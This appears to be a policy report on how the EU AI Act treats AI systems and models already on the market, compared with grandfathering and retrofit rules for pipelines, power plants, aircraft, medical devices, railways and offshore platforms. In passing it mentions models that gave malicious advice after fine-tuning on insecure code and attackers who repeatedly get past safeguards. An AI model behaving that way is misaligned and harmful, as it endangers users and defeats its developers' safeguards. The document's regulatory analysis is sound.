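Developers that put a **general-purpose model** on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027, but no permanent exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a developer does not have to retrain an older model, or make it "unlearn" data, if it cannot undo what it did in the past, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate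 burden. The developer must disclose and justify any such gap in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training content.

If a model was still in training on 2 August 2025, its developer had to comply from the day of release, without the extra two years. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. In its guidelines, it invited developers that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply.

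**Systems that generate content** have a short grace period. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026. According to the European Parliament, negotiators agreed on that date in May, and it was earlier than the one first proposed. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on 20 July, according to Mayer Brown (2026), 13 days before the duty began for new systems. Marking is the closest thing to a retrofit in Article 111, because the provider must change an existing product's output.

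The Act's bans also apply to older high-risk systems. Since 2 December 2026, they have covered AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A company that wants to keep supplying an older generator may therefore have to add safeguards.

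### Three products on one timeline

The table follows three invented products: a language model, an image generator and a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs.

| Date | Product | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Language model | The developer releases it in the EU, about seven weeks before the duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 1 May 2026 | Image generator | The company launches it |
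| 2 August 2026 | Image generator | The marking duty begins, but the company has four more months |
| 2 December 2026 | Image generator | The company must mark its images and have safeguards against the newly banned material |
| 1 March 2027 | CV-ranking tool | The vendor sells the first copy |
| 2 August 2027 | Language model | The developer must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary |
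| 2 December 2027 | CV-ranking tool | The high-risk rules begin, but the tool is exempt |
| 5 June 2028 | CV-ranking tool | The vendor sells the same design to 200 more employers, and it is still exempt |
| 15 January 2029 | CV-ranking tool | The vendor adds analysis of video interviews, probably a significant change, so the tool must comply in full |

If the vendor never changed the CV-ranking tool, private employers could use it indefinitely. A rival that launched an identical tool on 3 December 2027 would have to meet all the high-risk requirements first. The exemption therefore favours the established company, even though both tools pose the same risk to applicants.

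One product can also have several deadlines. If the language model's developer had also launched a chatbot based on it in June 2025, the developer would have had to mark the chatbot's text by December 2026, eight months before the model's documentation was due.

### When a changed system loses its exemption

The exemption for high-risk systems depends on what counts as a significant change. Under Recital 177 of the Act, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

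This definition is hard to apply to an exempt system, which may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act. Without that assessment, nobody can look up which changes the provider planned for. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes the same problem with general-purpose systems, which also lack an assessed starting point.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer whose AI system has passed a conformity assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, together they probably amount to a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

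- The retailer uses the system for all its jobs, without altering the software.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly.

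When a frontier developer retires an old model, its customers have to move to a new one, and some could lose an exemption from the new standard because of a decision they did not make.

A change to one system can also affect another that nobody has changed. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on newer patient data, as planned. This makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those used to validate it, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

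The European Commission has been slow to explain what counts as a substantial modification. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, dealt only with which systems are high-risk. In June, Schnurr reported that guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation. His paper was part of a project supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the Commission defines the term, although he alone is responsible for the paper's contents.

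### When a changed model becomes a new model

For general-purpose models, the Commission's answer depends on who makes the change. It counts the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities, as the start of the model's lifecycle, and anything the developer does to the model after that, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says later work by the original developer is "never a new model".

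Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the company used more than a third as much computing power for the modification as went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the most advanced models.

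| Change | Made by the original developer | Made by another company |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with little computing power | Same model | Usually no new provider |
| Further training with more than a third of the original computing power | Same model | The company becomes the provider of a new model |
| Adding tools, such as web browsing | Same model | Not caught by the computing test |
| Altering filters or other safeguards without retraining | Same model | Not caught by the computing test |
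| A new large pre-training run | New model | New model |

The computing test is simple to apply, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to let most companies build on existing models without excessive regulation. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers object that fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original computing power has materially changed what models can do. The researchers whose models gave malicious advice after being fine-tuned to write insecure code also needed less than a third of the original computing power.

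Adding tools may not require any training, so Harrow Lane AI may have used ordinary software to add web browsing and code execution in its November update. The guidelines describe the one-third test as indicative and require a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still find that another company's change was significant. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as companies use more computing power on them.

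An updated model's old test results may no longer be valid, even if it is treated as the same model. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and keep its documentation up to date.

If Harrow Lane had released its model in June 2025, the Act's later deadline would have covered the November update too. The company could have made the update in 2026 and still had until August 2027 to comply, unless it had promised more by signing the code of practice. This gap is temporary, and it matters less for companies that often train new models from scratch. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

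### How older safety standards admit existing software

Engineers in other industries faced this problem before AI developers did. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has had a clause on "legacy software" since 2015. The clause covers software that is legally on the market but whose manufacturer cannot show that its development followed the current standard.

The manufacturer first reviews reports from users, including accidents and near misses, and assesses the risks of continued use. It then compares its records with those the standard requires. It must have records of tests on the complete software, but it has to recreate other missing documents only if they would reduce risk enough to justify the work. Finally, it carries out its plan for closing the gaps and records which version it assessed and why people can keep using it.

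This is the fifth choice, a justification for each product, with a minimum amount of testing. A similar clause for AI could excuse a developer from reconstructing lost training records but still require it to test the old model for dangerous capabilities. Because the justification is for a particular version, a developer that updated its model every six weeks would have to keep checking whether the justification still applied.

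Two other standards let a company use a product's record in service as evidence. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, calls this a "proven in use" argument. The company must show that the part and its conditions of use are the same as before or very similar. It must also have kept track of changes and incidents in the field.

ISO 26262 requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident for a part used in functions where a failure could do the most harm. A million cars that each run 400 hours a year would reach this total in three years. That record is enough to conclude, with 70% confidence, that the part causes fewer than one such incident per billion hours.

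IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems such as those in factories and chemical plants, also accepts proven-in-use arguments. Its guidance on using statistics to judge existing software requires that past uses resemble future ones, that the past uses be statistically independent of each other, and that there be a reliable way to detect any failure.

### What a clean record can prove

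The mathematics behind such arguments is short. Suppose a product fails in a proportion *p* of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

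| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

To support the claim that a model fails less than once in ten million uses, a developer needs about 30 million uses without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47 million.

If Harrow Lane's model handled two million conversations a day, it would reach 30 million in 15 days. But most of those conversations would be about recipes, homework or computer code, and could not reveal whether the model helps people make weapons. If one conversation in 10,000 touched on dangerous biology, the company would see 200 relevant conversations a day and would need about 410 years to reach 30 million. In a six-week release cycle it would see 8,400, which gives an upper bound of only about 1 in 2,800.

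Even that bound requires the conditions in IEC 61508 to hold, and AI models often break them.

A clean record applies only to the version of the model that produced it. When Harrow Lane releases an update, its count of failure-free conversations goes back to zero unless it can show that the update did not affect the relevant behaviour. Adding up the conversations from eight versions would assume that all eight fail equally often, which is what the company is trying to establish. An AI developer that left a model unchanged for years, as a car maker can with a proven part, would soon fall behind its competitors.

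The formula treats past uses as a fair sample of future ones, an assumption that fails when attackers adapt. An attacker looks for the request most likely to get past the safeguards, repeats it and may share it with others. Thirty million harmless conversations with ordinary customers would not reveal how often such requests succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* found that attackers with ten attempts succeed about half the time. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 7%, or roughly 670,000 times the target of one in ten million.

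**Failures go unseen.** A developer may never find out that its chatbot gave someone dangerous instructions, whereas a car's brake failure often causes a crash that can be investigated. If the developer's monitoring catches a proportion *d* of failures, the upper bound becomes 3/(*d* × *n*), so a developer that notices one failure in ten needs 300 million clean uses instead of 30 million. It also has to know *d*, which is difficult to measure because its records don't include the failures it missed. For a model that people download and run on their own computers, *d* may be close to zero, and years without a reported failure may prove very little.

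## What happened in industries that exempted existing products?

In 1970, US regulators let old gas pipelines keep running based on their operating history, without the pressure test that new ones had to pass. Rules for power plants, aircraft and medical devices made similar allowances for existing products or designs. Critics have blamed all four exemptions for later harm, but in most cases other failures contributed too.

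### Gas pipelines

Every gas transmission pipeline has a maximum operating pressure. Engineers can check that a line will withstand it by filling the pipe with water and raising the pressure well above the maximum for a set time. California began requiring this hydrostatic test for new lines in 1961, and the federal government followed in 1970. In populated areas, the test pressure had to be 1.5 times the maximum, so a line meant to run at up to 400 pounds per square inch (psi) had to withstand 600 psi.

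Older lines that had never had the test were exempt. Their operators could set a line's pressure limit at the highest pressure it had reached between 1965 and 1970. Regulators added this exemption at the last stage of rulemaking, so the public had no chance to comment on it, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. The Federal Power Commission had argued that thousands of miles of pipe laid before 1952 followed the codes of the time but could not keep running at existing pressures under the proposed rule.

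On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline called Line 132 burst in San Bruno, California. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipe failed at a badly welded seam in a section that its owner, the utility PG&E, had installed in 1956. Hall (2020) noted in testimony to the California Senate that PG&E's records described the line as seamless.

The Federal Power Commission's argument did not apply to this section of pipe. By 1956 the industry had a voluntary standard for pressure testing, and PG&E had not followed it. The clause therefore covered pipes whether or not they had met the old standards.

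The exemption also left the lines it covered with less proof of a safety margin. A new line with a limit of 400 psi had already held 600 psi. The rules on safety valves could let the pressure in any line rise as much as 10% above its limit. For a line with a 400 psi limit, that meant 440 psi, which might be more than an exempt line had ever held.

A separate rule made matters worse by letting operators assume that flaws from manufacture or construction were stable, and skip inspecting for them, as long as the pressure didn't exceed its highest level in the previous five years. PG&E raised the pressure to 400 psi in 2003 and again in 2008 to renew that maximum, which let it avoid inspecting the seams. A federal official later testified that nobody had intended the rule to be used this way. Research from 2004 had already found that operators could rule out the growth of such flaws only in pipes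 that had passed a test at 1.25 times their pressure limit or more.

The NTSB mainly blamed PG&E's poor quality control in 1956 and its later failure to find and remove the defective pipe, and listed the state and federal exemptions as contributing factors. State auditors had examined PG&E's safety programme in 2005 and 2010 and missed almost all of the problems. But the NTSB concluded that a pressure test would probably have exposed the bad weld, and that the exemption clause had no safety justification.

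More than half of the country's onshore gas transmission lines, about 180,000 miles, predated the 1970 rule. One explosion cannot show how dangerous the rest were, and the federal regulator did not track how many relied on the exemption.

### Power plants

In 1977, Congress introduced New Source Review, a permit programme that requires new or substantially modified industrial plants to meet strict pollution limits. For a large new coal boiler, this effectively meant installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run.

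Existing boilers kept their exemption unless their owners made a major modification. Legislators expected the exemptions to end as old plants retired, since coal plants were then thought to last about 30 years. Yet over 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018. By the early 1980s, engineers could refurbish an old plant well enough to keep it in regular service, which became more attractive than building a new one with pollution controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air*.

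Economists had a simple explanation for the delay, which Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, sets out. Suppose a machine brings in net revenue of *NR* a year before maintenance, and its maintenance cost *C* rises with age. In a competitive market, its owner should retire it at the age *T* when maintenance uses up the revenue:

*NR* = *C*(*T*)

When a rule makes new machines more expensive, they must earn more to be worth building. Companies build fewer of them until the price of what they produce rises, which also raises the revenue from old machines. Suppose an old plant earns $30 million a year before maintenance, and maintenance costs $10 million now and rises by $1 million a year. The owner would close it in 20 years. If the rule for new plants raises the old plant's revenue to $35 million, the owner would wait 25 years. If new plants are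 much cleaner than old ones, a stricter rule for new plants can increase total pollution for a time.

Studies have found such delays. Stavins reports research by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, who found that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. But they mostly did not find that older plants had significantly higher emissions. One possible reason is that the fuel efficiency of new coal plants had stopped improving in the 1970s.

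Bialek and colleagues had more detailed data, including state pollution rules, and compared exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review. They estimated that exemption had three effects:

- An exempt boiler was 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year. This may sound small, but few boilers retire in any one year, and it equals 84% of the average retirement rate.
- It ran for about 787 more hours a year.
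- It emitted about two more pounds of sulphur dioxide per megawatt of capacity for each hour it ran.

They calculated that without the exemption, the older boilers in their study would have emitted 1.6 million fewer tons of sulphur dioxide in 1998, out of 5.2 million. They put the damage from the extra pollution that year at $65 billion. This implies about $40,000 of harm per ton, and a lower estimate per ton would reduce the total in proportion. The figures come from a working paper. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) published a later version in a journal under the same title.

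The threat of losing an exemption can also discourage owners from improving a plant. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that when the government enforced the rule on modifications more strictly, owners invested less in plants that were at risk of losing their exemptions. It found no discernible effect on emissions or on inputs other than capital. An earlier version, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found suggestive evidence that plants lasted longer where environmental rules were strictest.

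Bushnell and Wolfram studied how owners responded to stricter enforcement, and their results are compatible with those of Bialek and colleagues, who studied the effect of the exemption itself. An old boiler may emit far more than a new one with a scrubber, even if cutting investment in the old boiler doesn't make it any dirtier.

The rule's effect depended heavily on what counted as a modification. Routine maintenance did not trigger the rule, and from 1999 the government sued several utilities for describing major rebuilding work as routine. EPA (2004) estimated that pollution controls on the 97 units in its enforcement cases could cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 1.75 million tons a year. In October 2003, the agency had exempted replacements of equivalent parts that cost less than 20% of the unit's value and met certain other conditions. Under this exemption, the owner of a unit worth $500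 million could spend almost $100 million on replacement parts without a permit. A federal court later struck down the exemption.

Exempt plants still faced some regulation. States set their own limits, and Bialek and colleagues found that strict state rules reduced the advantage of being exempt. From the 1990s, old and new boilers also had to hold permits for their sulphur dioxide under a national trading scheme. A study described in Kizielewicz's *New Study Looks at Effects of Clean Air Act on Power Plants* found that air-pollution laws led to large, lasting falls in output and productivity at fossil-fuel plants that opened before 1963, which suggests that old plants also bore heavy costs. Even so, at least 56% of large coal boilers had no sulphur dioxide controls in 2004, according to figures in the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution*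 (2006).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regularly updates its design rules, and a completely new airliner has to meet the latest version. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can follow older versions of some rules. Under the "changed product rule", 14 CFR 21.101, it may do so if the older version is adequate and one of these conditions holds:

- The change is not significant.
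- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the latest version would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

Boeing applied in 2012 to have the 737 MAX approved as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX had to meet a mix of rules from 1967, 2012 and the years between. Its certificate listed exceptions for about 40 regulations.

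The 737 MAX only partly met 14 CFR 25.1322, a newer requirement on the alerts that tell pilots something is wrong. It did not have to meet some of the rule's provisions, including one on limiting the effects of false and nuisance alerts. Boeing also did not have to apply all of a related rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, on equipment that pilots use. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the certificate wrongly implied that this second rule applied to the whole aircraft.

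The MAX also had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too steeply at low speed. MCAS relied on sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people. Preliminary evidence suggested that both accidents involved an interaction between the sensors and MCAS.

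The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. But the rule required a fresh assessment only of whatever changed and whatever the change affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside that assessment even though they affected MCAS. The panel recommended that manufacturers also assess the parts of an aircraft that affect a change.

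According to the panel, the process worked for individual changes but dealt poorly with their combined effects and with how pilots would respond. FAA guidance on when an aircraft needed a completely new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count changes to software or the crew's role. The rules had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety features.

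The exemption only partly explains why the FAA missed the danger of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control system. Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that Boeing employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf faced "undue pressures". If the MAX had needed a new certificate, the FAA would have looked at more of the aircraft, but it might still have missed the danger without better information from Boeing.

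In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems, and required the agency to work with foreign regulators on the rules for changed designs. It also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any airliner whose alerting system fell short of the modern standard. Two versions of the MAX were still waiting for approval when the two years ended, and Congress exempted them on the condition that the MAX received other safety improvements.

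### Medical devices

In the United States, many medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate, and usually does not have to run a clinical trial. This route dates from a 1976 law that tightened regulation of medical devices. The law let many existing devices stay on sale, and manufacturers could use them as predicates for new ones.

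The exemption can therefore extend well beyond the products it first covered. A device cleared in this way can become the predicate for a second device, and the second for a third. Small differences may add up. Suppose each new device fails 5% more often than its predicate, and the comparison is too crude to detect the difference. After ten generations, the failure rate would be 63% higher than the original device's, although every application looked acceptable. The EU code of practice relies on a similar comparison between a new AI model and its reference model.

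Problems with a predicate may also carry over to its successors. In a 2023 study in JAMA, Kadakia and colleagues found that devices were more likely to have a serious recall if their predicates had also had one. This does not prove that the clearance route caused the recalls. Some types of device are riskier than others, and manufacturers often choose their own earlier products as predicates, so both devices may have weaknesses that come from the same factory or design team. Requiring a trial for every new version would delay useful improvements, including fixes for faults in the predicate.

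### How the exemptions did harm

The evidence that exemptions delay replacement is strongest for power plants. The rules for new plants gave owners a direct financial reason to keep old ones, and researchers could compare many boilers over many years. Power plants also provide the clearest evidence that exemptions discourage improvement. An owner who upgraded a plant too much could lose the plant's exemption. A vendor whose AI software is exempt under the EU's AI Act has a similar reason to avoid changing it significantly.

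At San Bruno, the bigger problem was missing evidence. The 1970 clause accepted a record of past pressure instead of a test, and nobody learned that the pipe was defective until it burst. With the 737 MAX, regulators had evidence about the old sensors but too little about how they would work with the new software.

An old design can also become a reason to exempt a product. The 737's basic computer architecture dated from the 1960s, which made some later safety advances impractical to add, and impracticality was one of the grounds for an exception. Line 132 had sharp bends and valves that blocked modern inspection tools. Those tools could have detected the bad weld, but PG&E would have had to modify the pipe substantially to use them.

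### The case for exemptions

Exemptions often save money, at least at first, because it usually costs less to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an existing one. Exemptions also reassure investors that the rules won't change after they have spent their money. Many people consider exemptions fair, though owners of new plants may disagree, since they have to compete with older plants that avoid the cost.

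A strict rule may also be impossible to pass without an exemption, and the result may be a weaker rule for everyone, or no rule. People who already own something can organise against a rule that would make them change it, but future buyers of a new product are harder to organise. In the 1960s, for example, California car owners successfully fought a requirement to add pollution controls to their vehicles. Established companies may even welcome strict rules that apply only to new plants.

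Standards that exempt existing products can still bring benefits. Stavins describes research by Gruenspecht on the US emission standards for new cars that took effect in 1981. The standards raised prices and cut sales of new cars by 2% to 5% over the first five years, so people kept older, dirtier cars for longer. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards. But the old cars eventually wore out, and by 1990 emissions were 4.5% lower.

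Existing products also have a service history, so a component that has worked for decades may be safer than an untested replacement. The FAA's certification process as a whole had an excellent record before the MAX. In the five years before the panel reported, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. But neither Line 132 nor the 737's sensors would have met the conditions for a "proven in use" argument. Line 132 had carried gas for decades while the flaw in its seam grew unnoticed, and the sensors had a long record, but not with MCAS acting on their readings.

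Regulators can reduce the harm without making every owner alter an old product. Gruenspecht calculated that paying $250 for each 15-year-old car scrapped would have cut emissions further than the new-car standards alone. Stavins favours a limit on total pollution with tradable permits, so that old and new plants face the same cost for each ton they emit. This works for sulphur dioxide, which inspectors can measure at the chimney. Tradable permits would be much harder to apply to AI models, because nobody has a comparable unit for the risk that each model adds.

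Stavins expects exemptions to do the most damage when products last a long time, when newer ones are much cleaner and when old ones get worse with age. If a developer withdraws an AI model after two years, exempting it can do only limited harm of this kind. A model that people have downloaded may stay in use much longer, and it can become more dangerous without changing if attackers find new ways around its safeguards.

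## What happened in industries that made existing operators comply?

Some regulators have given the owners of existing equipment a deadline to comply rather than an exemption. In the 1890s, American railways had to put new couplers and brakes on their old freight cars. In the 2010s, they had to equip their locomotives with computers that can stop a train. In Britain, oil companies had to justify in writing the safety of every existing offshore platform. The US nuclear regulator can also order changes at plants already running, but it usually has to show that the extra safety is worth the cost.

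### Couplers and brakes on US railways

Most American freight cars in the 1880s had link-and-pin couplers. To join two cars, a worker stood between them as they rolled together, guided a metal link into place and had to pull his hand away before the cars crushed it. Americans called the device the "man killer", according to the International Labour Office's *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*.

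The Safety Appliance Act of 2 March 1893 gave railroads nearly five years, until 1 January 1898, to replace these couplers on cars used in interstate trade. The new couplers had to lock on impact and release without anyone stepping between the cars. Each train also needed enough cars with air brakes for the driver to control the train's speed from the locomotive, so that brakemen no longer had to work hand brakes from the tops of moving cars.

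U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* set a fine of only $100 per violation, but it pressured railroads in other ways. A company that had fitted enough brakes could refuse other companies' cars that lacked them. Courts could no longer treat a worker injured by an illegal car as having accepted the risk, which made it easier to sue. The law also gave the industry's association 90 days to choose a standard coupler height. If the association failed, the government would set one. The regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, adopted the association's proposal that June.

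Some railroads had started installing safety equipment before the law required it. The share of vehicles with automatic couplers rose from less than 8% in 1889 to about 25% by mid-1893, according to Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* explains that the new equipment made railways more productive as well as safer. According to notes published by Stanford University, 75% to 80% of Northern Pacific freight cars had air brakes in 1891, when many other companies had barely begun installing them.

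Even so, the industry missed the deadline. In December 1897 the regulator gave the companies that had asked for more time another two years, and required them to report their progress every six months (Interstate Commerce Commission's *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*). The railroads later asked for a further extension, citing delays and great expense at a hearing (Utah Digital Newspapers' *Ask Still Further Time*). The regulator gave them seven more months, until 1 August 1900 (Interstate Commerce Commission's *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*).

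The table combines equipment figures from the International Labour Office with accident figures from McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993). The accident rates cover trainmen, the workers who ran the trains and coupled the cars.

| Year to 30 June | Vehicles with automatic couplers | Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Coupling injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 25% | 1.73 | 49 |
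| 1894 | 27% | 1.13 | 35 |
| 1897 | 51% | 0.91 | 29 |
| 1900 | 94% | 0.98 | 20 |
| 1902 | 98% | 0.63 | 11 |
| 1904 | 99% | 1.06 | 14 |

The share of vehicles with automatic couplers rose by about four percentage points a year between 1889 and 1893, and by more than 14 points a year between 1897 and 1900. At the earlier pace, the industry would have reached 94% in about 1910. Adoption might have sped up without the law, as railroads scrapped old cars and bought new ones, but a rush around the deadlines suggests that the law brought the change forward by several years.

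The International Labour Office put the reduction in deaths at 70% to 80% and in injuries at 80% to 90%. Those figures depend on starting from 1893, which was an unusually bad year. The death rate fell by a third the next year, when a depression had reduced traffic but few more cars had the new couplers. From 1894 to 1902, deaths per trainman fell 45% and injuries fell by more than two-thirds.

The death rate then rose again, although almost every car had the new equipment, before falling to 0.70 in 1908. Busier railways may explain part of the rise. A 1901 law also required monthly accident reports, so the later figures may include accidents that companies would once have left out. Injuries stayed far below their old level throughout.

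A comparison with Britain, which kept manual couplings, strengthens the evidence that automatic couplers reduced deaths. According to Aldrich, coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen fell from 1.20 to 0.78 in the United States between 1895 and 1901, but only from 0.83 to 0.74 in Britain. Over the same years, American trainmen's death rate from all causes rose from 6.45 to 7.35, so a general improvement in safety cannot explain the fall in coupling deaths.

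British officials had also considered requiring automatic couplers. In 1908, the chairman of an official committee questioned whether the small number of accidents justified the expense, and worried about the danger to workers during the changeover. The International Labour Office later estimated that coupling accidents killed about 225 railway workers a year in eleven European countries without automatic couplers.

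### Safety cases for North Sea platforms

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen found faults in how companies built and ran British offshore installations, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. Cullen's report of November 1990 recommended that every operator submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its installation was acceptably safe.

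Britain's nuclear industry had been using safety cases since 1965. For a platform, the operator had to describe the installation and its safety management system, identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, and assess the risks. It also had to show that it had reduced those risks as far as was reasonably practicable, which means that an operator can leave out a safety measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Cullen also wanted each case to show that the crew would have a refuge where they could survive a fire until they escaped.

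Operators of existing platforms had to submit a safety case by 30 November 1993, and from 30 November 1995 they could not operate without an accepted one. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wanted the two years in between to assess the cases and agree on improvements. Tony Barrell, the head of its offshore division, warned that operators who submitted late might not get a decision in time to keep operating, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadlines Set for New U.K. Offshore Safety Rules*.

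*Offshore Safety*, in Hansard, the record of the British parliament, shows that 214 of the 215 safety cases expected from offshore operators arrived by the first deadline, 30 November. The other came from Norway a day late.

HSE staff then examined each case and sent the operator an "issue note" about anything that needed an answer. The operator could try to resolve the problem before the official in charge recommended accepting or rejecting the case, and the HSE told both the operator and its workforce the result (Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*).

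By the second deadline, the HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. But the HSE accepted many of them only after operators had committed to major improvements, and it could enforce those commitments because breaking an accepted safety case was an offence. Some of the physical work was therefore still unfinished when the industry met the 1995 deadline.

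The industry's trade association later said that companies had spent about £1 billion on safety before Cullen reported. Some of this went on valves, required by separate regulations, that cut off the flow of oil and gas from pipelines. The £1 billion is therefore not the cost of the safety cases, and the valves may have contributed as much as the cases to any later improvement in safety.

No accident on a British platform has killed as many people since Piper Alpha. But Piper Alpha was the only disaster on that scale in more than twenty years of drilling in British waters, so the absence of another does not show how much the new regime reduced the risk. The evidence that the regime changed practice is better, because many operators had to promise major work before the HSE would accept their safety cases.

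A safety case can also become a formality. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, uses the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. The offshore regime had some protection against this because the HSE could question an operator's argument and stop its platform from operating.

### Automatic train-stopping systems

In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress responded a month later with a law requiring positive train control (PTC) by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

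In positive train control (PTC), a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and receives signals and speed limits by radio. It calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. The system must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch set the wrong way.

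Railroads finished the work in December 2020, five years late. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that needed it. Several problems had caused the delay:

- **Shared specifications.** A locomotive often runs on another company's track, so its computer has to understand that company's signals. The law required this compatibility before the industry had finished writing the technical specifications for it.
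- **Different systems.** Amtrak already had its own form of train control on its busy line between Washington and Boston. Trains that ran both there and on freight lines had to work with two designs.
- **Radio spectrum.** The large freight companies jointly bought frequencies for PTC, but some commuter railways struggled to find any they could buy or lease in crowded cities.
- **Antennas.** The railroads planned to put up more than 20,000. In 2013 the communications regulator told them to stop until it had decided how to review the effects on historic and tribal sites, and it did not settle on a faster procedure until 2014.
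- **Suppliers and money.** Few companies made the equipment, and public commuter railways had to pay for it from tight budgets.

By autumn 2015, railroads were warning that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals in January because they could not do so legally. Congress gave them until the end of 2018, and up to two more years if they had installed the equipment and met other milestones.

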